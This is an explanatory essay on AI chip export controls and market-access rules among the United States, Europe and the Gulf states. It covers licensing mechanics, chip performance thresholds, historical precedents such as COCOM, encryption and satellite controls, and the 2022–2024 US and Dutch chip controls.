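# Export controls and unilateral AI rules in the competition between the United States, Europe and the Gulf states

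## What export controls and AI rules can reach

Export controls on artificial intelligence require companies to get a government's permission before sending advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines, software or know-how abroad. The United States has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. Since June 2026, it has also at times controlled who may use certain AI models. The European Union regulates the models that companies sell on its market, wherever the developer is based. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, offer money, electricity and building sites in exchange for chips.

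Many of these restrictions are unilateral, meaning that one government (or the EU) imposes them without matching limits elsewhere. They can therefore harm whoever imposes them in three ways. Companies can move their work abroad (relocation), customers can change supplier (substitution), and rivals can narrow the gap in capability (catch-up). The likelihood of each outcome depends first on who controls which part of the AI supply chain.

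### From chip design to network access

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, lists the chips' designers as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. Nvidia's chips alone supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The American companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type of memory. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which combines it with the processor in a finished package.

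TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on specialised machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex one, which weighs about 165 tons and uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply many of the other machines in a chip plant, which matters for the law described below.

China is strongest further upstream in the supply chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. On balance, though, China is more dependent than the United States, with 2.7 times the exposure to semiconductor supply shocks, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing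 chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Finished chips go into data centres, where each draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The Gulf states contribute energy and capital to these data centres. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of chips together for weeks, producing a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. The makers of the most capable American models mostly keep the weights to themselves, and customers send requests over a network to a data centre that may be in another country.

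Governments have less control at each later stage of this chain. A 165-ton machine is hard to smuggle, whereas a file of model weights can cross a border in hours, and a paying user can use a model remotely without moving anything. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons why governments start with hardware: large computing sites are detectable because they consume so much power, sellers can deny buyers access to advanced chips, and the number of calculations is a measurable, if rough, proxy for what a model can do. Training data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

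A country can hold a link in the AI supply chain because a company has its headquarters there or because the work happens there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map the two separately. Swiss-based companies occupy nine positions in the supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms occupy one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection is enough by itself to give a government control. An American cloud company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would be within reach of both the United States, where the company is based, and the United Arab Emirates, where the data centre is located.

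### Where the compute is

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI published the most recent estimates of AI compute by location, based on customs records. These records can track advanced AI chips because almost all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same article gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of compute is lower because many of those chips are weaker models.

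Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Older figures came from lists of known computing clusters. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Such lists miss much of the world's capacity. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20% of it, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in such data as lower bounds. The two methods are very different but give similar figures for the American share, which is reassuring.

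The evidence for Europe and the Gulf is much thinner. The customs count leaves about 18% for all countries other than the United States and China combined. Europe and the Gulf share that with Japan, Malaysia, India and others, so together they hold less than 18%. According to the Carnegie paper, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, reports a modelling assumption by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that in 2026 the United States has 87%, China 11% and the rest of the world around 2%. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the customs data.

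The Gulf's importance rests mostly on planned data centres. Europe 2031 lists announced capacity of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts across three sites in Saudi Arabia. At 1,000 watts a chip, and allowing for cooling and other equipment, 5 gigawatts would power a few million chips. However, the announced sites are still a long way from being running data centres, and they need chips that the US government licenses.

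Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rent their chips, so the companies that own compute are not always the ones using it.

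### How an American export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises US export controls. The previous statute had lapsed for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until the 2018 act gave them a permanent legal basis. The act also exempts export-control rules from the usual public notice and comment and from most court review, which helps to explain why chip rules can change overnight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences, usually after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

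An exporter first classifies the product using BIS's list of controlled items, where code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups, including D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for states under a US arms embargo, such as China. In 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to groups D:1 and D:4, which brought in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim recounted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The buyer's home country also matters, so a seller needs a licence to ship controlled chips to a Chinese company's data centre even in Singapore.

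If the code and the destination together require a licence, the exporter checks for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, lets sellers ship certain less powerful chips after telling BIS in advance, but it does not cover top-tier data-centre chips.

A product that passes all these tests can still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it. These end-use controls apply when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the goods will serve a forbidden purpose, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or on certain Chinese supercomputers. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to sell them goods that other buyers can get without one. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter.

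BIS then reviews the application under a stated policy. If the policy is "case by case" review, the exporter has a real chance of approval. If it is a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects the application unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Chip controls are weakest after the sale. Ansari observes that they depend on being able to verify who is using the chips and for what, and to detect diversion, which means passing goods on to a buyer or use that the licence does not allow. The controls themselves do not provide either ability. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives some idea of the consequences.

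### Scoring a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

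Nvidia advertises the server version of its H100 chip, released in 2022, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for data in which half the entries are zero. The rule excludes this shortcut, which halves the speed to about 989 trillion operations, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates. The score is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the rule's threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. (Where the scores differ, the highest one counts.) The H100's predecessor from 2020, the A100, scores 4,992, just above the threshold.

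If the limit used TPP alone, a designer could split one big processor into several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. To prevent this, BIS added performance density in 2023, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest tier if its density reaches 5.92, and a second tier covers chips somewhat below these levels. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.

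Precise thresholds let chipmakers design products that fall just below them. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, while the second tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 or, for chips with a TPP above 1,600, a density of 3.2. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one it could export under those thresholds. The ratio fell to 3.54 once Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Both ratios are based on the assumption that the controls work and that no foreign company sells a comparable chip.

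Since January 2026, TPP has also affected how BIS reviews applications to export chips to China. According to the Compute Law Blog, BIS reviews exports from the United States case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and presumes denial above those limits. The blog places the H100 above the limits, which must be a mistake, because its TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H200's.

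TPP measures the theoretical peak performance of one chip. It does not account for memory, which often limits AI work in practice, or for how many chips a buyer owns. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

### Goods made outside the United States

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and the chip can be shipped from there to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. US law can still control the sale in several ways. The simplest is that US controls continue to apply to a product after it is exported. A company in Malaysia that resells an American product to China is "re-exporting" it and needs the same permission as a seller in Texas.

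Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The rule has several versions, which generally combine two tests. The first is whether the product comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential machinery does. The second is where the product is going, or to whom. An AI chip from almost any advanced plant meets the first test because the plant uses American machines. So a chip that a non-American firm designs and TSMC makes for a Chinese customer can need a US licence even though no American company is a party to the sale.

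Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item generally comes under US control if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to a heavily embargoed state such as Iran. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination count. If a European machine sells for $100 million and contains $20 million of such parts, its maker can ship it to most countries without US permission, but not to Iran. For certain chipmaking machines, BIS has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled American component may be enough to bring the machine under US control.

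These controls are extraterritorial, meaning that they try to bind people and goods outside the state's territory, and other governments do not always accept them as legitimate. Foreign companies mostly comply anyway, because BIS can fine them or put them on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American parts and software. Few chipmakers could survive that. The United States would lose this leverage if these companies could buy comparable products from suppliers outside the controls, a condition known as foreign availability.

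Del Sozzo and colleagues note that chip controls also do not stop users in a restricted country from renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, since only data crosses a border. Washington has tried to close that gap with a claim in June 2026 that network access to a model can be an export, and with a remote-access rule in November 2026. Both stretch the idea of an export well beyond the shipping of hardware.

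### Rules that attach to a market

A market-access rule sets conditions that anyone selling in a territory must meet, whether the product comes from Munich, California or Shenzhen. The main example in AI is the EU's AI Act. It has force abroad because AI companies are reluctant to give up a market of some 450 million people.

An export control denies a product to foreigners whether or not they have agreed to it, and it weakens when they find another supplier. A market-access rule leaves foreigners free to build and use what they like at home, but companies can respond by withholding or delaying their products, leaving the regulator's own citizens without them. Washington's power therefore depends on how hard it is for foreigners to find another supplier, and Brussels's on how hard it is for companies to replace European customers. The Gulf states are also customers but have far fewer users,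 and they bargain with cash and electricity.

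## Before 2022: earlier controls and the argument that restriction sends business abroad

American exporters complained about export controls long before the controls covered AI chips. They argued that foreign buyers would get the product from another country's supplier anyway, so the controls eliminated American jobs without protecting anyone. Supporters replied that foreign substitutes were usually worse, scarcer or later to arrive, and that the delay was worth some lost business.

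People on both sides of the AI debate now cite the same few precedents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares controls on AI models with the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, the American encryption controls of the 1990s and GPS. Commercial satellites are the other standard example, and the one with the most data.

### The Cold War embargo

In 1949 the United States passed its first peacetime export control law and, with its allies, set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Members met in Paris to agree on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The committee lasted until 1994 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe it as a gentlemen's agreement. It had no treaty status because some governments wanted to play down their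 discrimination against Soviet trade.

During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions to the embargo ran into the thousands each year. Washington also made concessions to keep allies in the group. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States let Britain sell slower computers to the East while keeping strict control over faster ones. Still, the United States was stricter than its partners. It was the only member to control re-exports, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

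American companies therefore worked under tighter rules than their competitors in Europe and Japan. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that these rules had cost the companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and reduced American employment by 188,000 jobs. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw export controls, denounced the panel's work. But the panel's report, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, called controls an appropriate response to Soviet technology-gathering, provided that the allies developed and applied them together.

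It is much harder to say whether COCOM held back the Soviet military, partly because American officials disagreed about how far behind it was and were almost certainly not all measuring the same thing. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had shrunk to four to six by the mid-1980s because of what the Soviets had bought and stolen. In 1986 the CIA put the Soviet lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years.

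The causes of the lag are also disputed. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* recounts that the CIA judged in 1986 that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet management more. Merton gives the example of Xerox, which sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union. Years later, in 1975, a survey found many of them unused, while 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. An economy that cannot use the technology it buys will lag even without an embargo. However, the historian Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability. Merton also notes that Moscow lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests they had some effect.

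The most famous breach shows how one supplier's sales can lead another to sell too. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment.

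COCOM probably slowed the Soviet Union somewhat, but nobody has separated its effect from that of central planning. The committee also had little trade to police, an advantage that later controls lack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Soviet and Chinese economies had largely cut themselves off from the West.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated it as a munition and, with exceptions for banks and a few others, refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. By January 1997, breaking one took three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so at that speed a 56-bit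 key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years.

In December 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limit on encryption exports to 56 bits. It allowed exports of any strength if the product had "key recovery", meaning that a third party held a spare key that the authorities could obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) explains the administration's reasoning. Americans could legally use any encryption they liked, and the administration did not expect to be able to change that. But most companies did not want to make separate versions for home and export, so a limit on exports would also affect what Americans bought.

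The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded that export rules had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. Netscape, an early web browser, came in a strong version sold in shops and a weaker 40-bit version that anyone could download. Most American users chose the download because it was easier to get.

Industry complained mainly about losing customers, and its main evidence was a count of foreign products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The best example was Brokat, a German company that began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software.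 By then encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American firms had lost the chance to sell much more than encryption.

A count of products is weak evidence of how many people use them, though. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. The survey built on an older one, whose compilers had brochures for all the foreign products but, as the National Research Council noted, had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. Several brochures described serious security flaws as features. More importantly, few foreign companies sold encryption built into ordinary software, which is what most people use, and American companies made over half of the world's sales in information technology.

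The committee therefore thought that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. But it noted that encryption was not widely used inside the United States either, where no limits applied, so some of the slow adoption abroad must have had other causes.

In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the restrictions and let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to any non-government customer outside the seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, which is right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from spreading. But senior intelligence officials had told the committee that they expected it to spread eventually and wanted to delay it, and they had some success in doing so.

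### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed shortly after launch. American companies helped investigate, and Congress suspected that they had taught China something about missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list, under the strict International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The French company Alcatel Space soon began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, built without controlled American parts, which could be launched on cheap Chinese rockets.

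The American share of the satellite market then fell, although sources disagree about how far. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) cites an official study showing a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%, and Merton reports one from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Officials blamed the controls. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that European manufacturers were using the "ITAR-free" label to draw away customers and engineers.

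Hoffner thinks the story is mostly wrong, and the evidence is good. The American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. The low point followed the dot-com crash, when several American satellite companies went bankrupt. The figures also count satellites in the year of launch, so many of those counted in the supposedly free years of 1996 to 1998 had been ordered earlier, under the old strict rules. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up on ITAR-free satellites by 2013. The State Department discovered that the company's best-selling model had never been ITAR-free, because several American suppliers had sold the company parts without a licence.

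Hoffner concedes that the American share might have been higher still under looser rules, and some business clearly left. In one official survey, American companies put their lost foreign sales for 2003 to 2006 at $2.35 billion, about 1% of the industry's revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. The losses were heaviest in China, where no satellite operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules after 1999, according to The Space Review. China was the main market for ITAR-free satellites and the country that Congress had meant to cut off. Congress loosened the rules with effect from 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China.

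A second survey, published in 2014, is more useful because it distinguishes between customers switching to foreign suppliers and companies moving work abroad. Of the American companies that answered, 223 (about 20%) thought that the rules had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free products. Only 23 (about 2%) had moved any production or research out of the United States because of the rules. The companies wanted looser rules, and the first figure reflects their opinion of their rivals' motives, whereas the second reflects what they reported about themselves.

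### GPS and Galileo

GPS is the closest of the four cases to remote access to an AI model, because the United States controlled a service that it supplied to the whole world. For years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access alone drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

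Russia and China are weak tests of the argument, since no military would want to depend on a rival's signal. Galileo is a better test because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies. Fear of being denied access was certainly one of their reasons. But Hoffner lists others that applied to European and Chinese space programmes in general, such as jobs and the hope that the technology would be useful elsewhere. Hoffner argues that both programmes would have gone ahead whatever the American export rules were. It is difficult to know how much each motive contributed.

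Europe launched its first Galileo test satellite in 2005 and opened the service in 2016. GPS kept its users, because most phones now use both systems. But the United States lost some of its power to threaten Europe, since switching off GPS would no longer leave Europeans without navigation.

### Foreign availability and chokepoints

The central issue in all of these disputes is foreign availability. US regulations consider the foreign product's quality and also require that enough of it be available to make the control ineffective. Even people who wanted tighter controls accepted the principle. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, from the COCOM years, concedes that a control serves no purpose if a truly comparable product is available and nobody can stop its sale.

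In the 1990s, US law required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product abroad, for products on the Commerce Department's list but not for those on the munitions list. Encryption and satellites both spent years on the munitions list, and this difference was one reason their manufacturers were keen to get them off it.

If a product has no comparable foreign supplier, a government that controls the supplier has power over everyone who needs the product. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed this idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks such as international payments tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States, for example, used records from SWIFT, the Belgian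 company that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorist money after 2001. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

Encryption controls were meant to preserve the government's ability to read foreign messages, and they also required companies to show it how their products worked. The chip controls that began in 2022 are closer to a chokepoint, which cuts off others' access.

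Lind and Mastanduno doubt that chokepoints stay effective for long. Politicians are tempted to add products that are not chokepoints, and each addition gives allies and their companies another reason to cheat. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed COCOM to tighten limits on personal computers, which were on sale almost everywhere by 1984. The target also learns to do without the restricted products. Woodward and Rogoyski add that coercion drives away bystanders too, who see what happened to the target and look for another supplier.

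This is a strong objection to using a chokepoint carelessly or for decades. It is weaker against a narrow control that lasts a few years, and neither pair of authors can say how quickly an alternative will appear.

### When companies follow a rule everywhere

Companies do not always flee a strict rule. Sometimes they adopt it worldwide, which the law professor Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect because so many of her examples came from the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions:

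- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules. (If another large market is stricter, companies will follow that one instead.)
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a rule about what companies may sell to them is hard to escape, whereas a tax on capital is much easier to avoid.
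- Making different versions for different markets costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The last condition is usually decisive. If a company can cheaply make a European version, Europeans get the strict product and everyone else gets the old one. The pressure for a single version can be strong, and it can work against a government's own citizens, as it did with Netscape. Washington did not want its 40-bit export limit to weaken encryption on American computers (it wanted strong products with spare keys), but a single downloadable version was convenient, so Americans got the weak one.

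Bradford's cases come mostly from areas such as chemicals, food safety, competition and privacy, so they do not settle whether the effect will hold for AI.

### Three kinds of shift, and how to measure leakage

The claim that restriction sends business abroad can mean relocation (companies move), substitution (customers switch to foreign suppliers) or catch-up (foreign rivals narrow the gap). Catch-up can happen even if no company relocates and no customer switches supplier.

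One shift can cause another, as when Brokat gained customers through substitution and used the income to catch up in other kinds of software. But each shift needs different evidence, and some are much more common in the precedents than others. COCOM was about catch-up. The losses in encryption and satellites were nearly all substitution, and the only count of relocation is the 23 companies in the satellite survey.

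Climate economists have a measure that helps here. When one country limits its carbon emissions, some factories close and others open abroad, and the economists want to know how much of the reduction is real. The same ratio works for AI:

leakage rate = activity that reappears abroad ÷ activity withdrawn at home

"Activity" can mean sales, research or compute, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same unit. Relocation and substitution both count as leakage, but catch-up counts only if the withdrawal causes it.

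In an example with invented numbers, a bloc of countries has 80 units of AI activity and an outsider has 5. The bloc then withdraws 20 units.

| | Bloc | Outsider | World total | Bloc's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 5 | 85 | 16 times |
| After, 0% leakage | 60 | 5 | 65 | 12 times |
| After, 25% leakage | 60 | 10 | 70 | 6 times |
| After, 75% leakage | 60 | 20 | 80 | 3 times |

Even with no leakage, the bloc's lead falls from 16 times to 12 because the bloc is doing less, so a shrinking lead does not prove that anything has gone abroad. Leakage makes a big difference when the outsider starts small. At 25% leakage, three-quarters of the bloc's reduction is not replaced abroad, but the outsider still doubles in size.

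If nothing leaks but the outsider grows from 5 to 10 for reasons of its own, the result looks exactly like the row for 25% leakage. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to know what the outsider would have done without the restriction. People who argue about Soviet semiconductors or Galileo are disagreeing about this.

Market shares are even less helpful. They always add up to 100%, so when one country's share falls, the others appear to gain, even if none of them made the lost sales. In the second row of the table, the bloc's share falls from 94% to 92% and the outsider's rises from 6% to 8%, although the outsider has gained no sales. Much of the case against the satellite rules relied on such figures.

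### Why the size of a lead might matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives one reason to care about leads in AI development. It presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

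A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number that measures how much it minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too slow its rival will overtake it by cutting precautions. Say that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the rival can win only by going below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is 0.2, so it has no reason to race. At any higher safety level it would. In general:

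highest safety level the leader can afford = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

At the same enmity, a team with a lead of 0.5 could take every precaution, while a team with a lead of 0.1 could reach a precaution level of only 0.2. In the model, more teams, greater enmity and, more surprisingly, better information about who is ahead can also raise the danger.

The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, that each team chooses once, and that teams cannot make agreements or check on one another. It also fixes each team's capability from the start, so no team can hire a rival's engineers or lose access to chips. The model therefore cannot show whether a restriction will create or strengthen a rival. It does give a reason to expect less caution if a restriction narrows the lead. By the same logic, a control that sets the rival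 back would leave the leader more room to be careful.

### What makes leakage high or low

Leakage depends first on whether customers can buy elsewhere. Toshiba's sale shows that a refusal achieves little when another company will supply the same machine. The encryption case shows that products in the same category are not always substitutes. A bank with its own experts could use a specialised German product, but most people wanted encryption that came with their ordinary software, and they had few foreign alternatives.

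For restriction to send business abroad, staff and capital must also be able to move. People could carry knowledge of encryption across a border, and an American company could legally sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add it. A satellite factory is much harder to move. Governments can also try to apply their rules to people as well as goods. One large American bank told the National Research Council committee that a US citizen working on its software in England might bring that software under American control. AI resembles both encryption and satellites, since model weights are easy to move and data centres are not.

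Control of inputs can keep leakage low even when a foreign rival exists. The "ITAR-free" satellites depended on American parts, and once the State Department noticed, they no longer offered a way around the rules. American control over chipmaking machines works in a similar way. But using this power gives foreigners a reason to escape it. In the 2014 survey, 257 companies thought the rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American parts or design them out of their products.

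Time also matters, because leakage measured soon after a restriction will usually be too low. In 1996 the National Research Council committee still wrote that foreign vendors had not filled the gap left by American encryption. Satellites take at least three years to go from order to launch, and Galileo began service eleven years after its first test satellite. Later measurements are not necessarily more accurate, because other things change in the meantime. A study of American satellite makers up to 2005 would have shown heavy losses, while one that ran to 2013 would have shown none.

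## 2022 to 2024: the United States draws the Netherlands and the Gulf into its chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States introduced export controls to stop China from buying advanced AI chips and from making its own. American law could block most of the chip sales, including sales of chips made abroad. Sales of chipmaking machines were harder to block, because Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the machines China needed most. A year later, Washington extended its chip licensing rules to the Gulf states, which made neither chips nor chipmaking machines but had plenty of money and close ties to Chinese suppliers.

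### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The rule required a licence to send China the chips and computers covered by two new codes, 3A090 and 4A090. It also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres.

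A second set of controls covered chipmaking. Exporters needed a licence for certain machines, and for any product under US jurisdiction that they knew was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant 16 nanometres or below. These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean newer generations. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a plant, even if they supplied nothing American. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

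BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications, but it would review case by case those for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries.

BIS called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international export-control group adopted a control of its own. No ally announced matching controls at the time, according to Just Security's *New US Semiconductor Export Controls Signify Dramatic Shift in Tech Relations*. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, contrasts this with the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier that year, when 37 other governments joined the United States in limiting high-tech exports. According to JD Supra, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said later in October that national security had required the agency to act at once while talks with the Dutch and others continued.

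The United States had two reasons for wanting allies to join its controls. One was the old worry about foreign availability, which War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* raised again. It applied mainly to Japan's Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in machines that etch circuits and deposit thin layers of material. China was the largest market for the big American toolmakers, and CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* warned that losing it would leave them less to spend on research.

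ASML was a different case. No American company makes comparable machines, so ASML was not going to gain sales that American companies lost. Washington wanted its help because China could not buy such machines from anyone else.

### Dutch licences

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The generation before its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) models uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, known as immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines. A chipmaker without EUV can instead expose the same layer several times on an immersion machine, although this is slower and wastes more silicon. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make the 7-nanometre processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023.

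In 2019, three years before the American rule, the Dutch government began withholding a licence for EUV exports to China after lobbying by the first Trump administration. As a result, the Dutch company ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants tighter controls, regards this as the policy's clearest success and says that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

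In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more chipmaking machines, without publishing the terms. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines. The requirement left out two older models that could also help to make advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over exports of those two models to advanced Chinese plants by lowering the de minimis threshold to zero. The Dutch government began requiring its own licence for both models in September 2024, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

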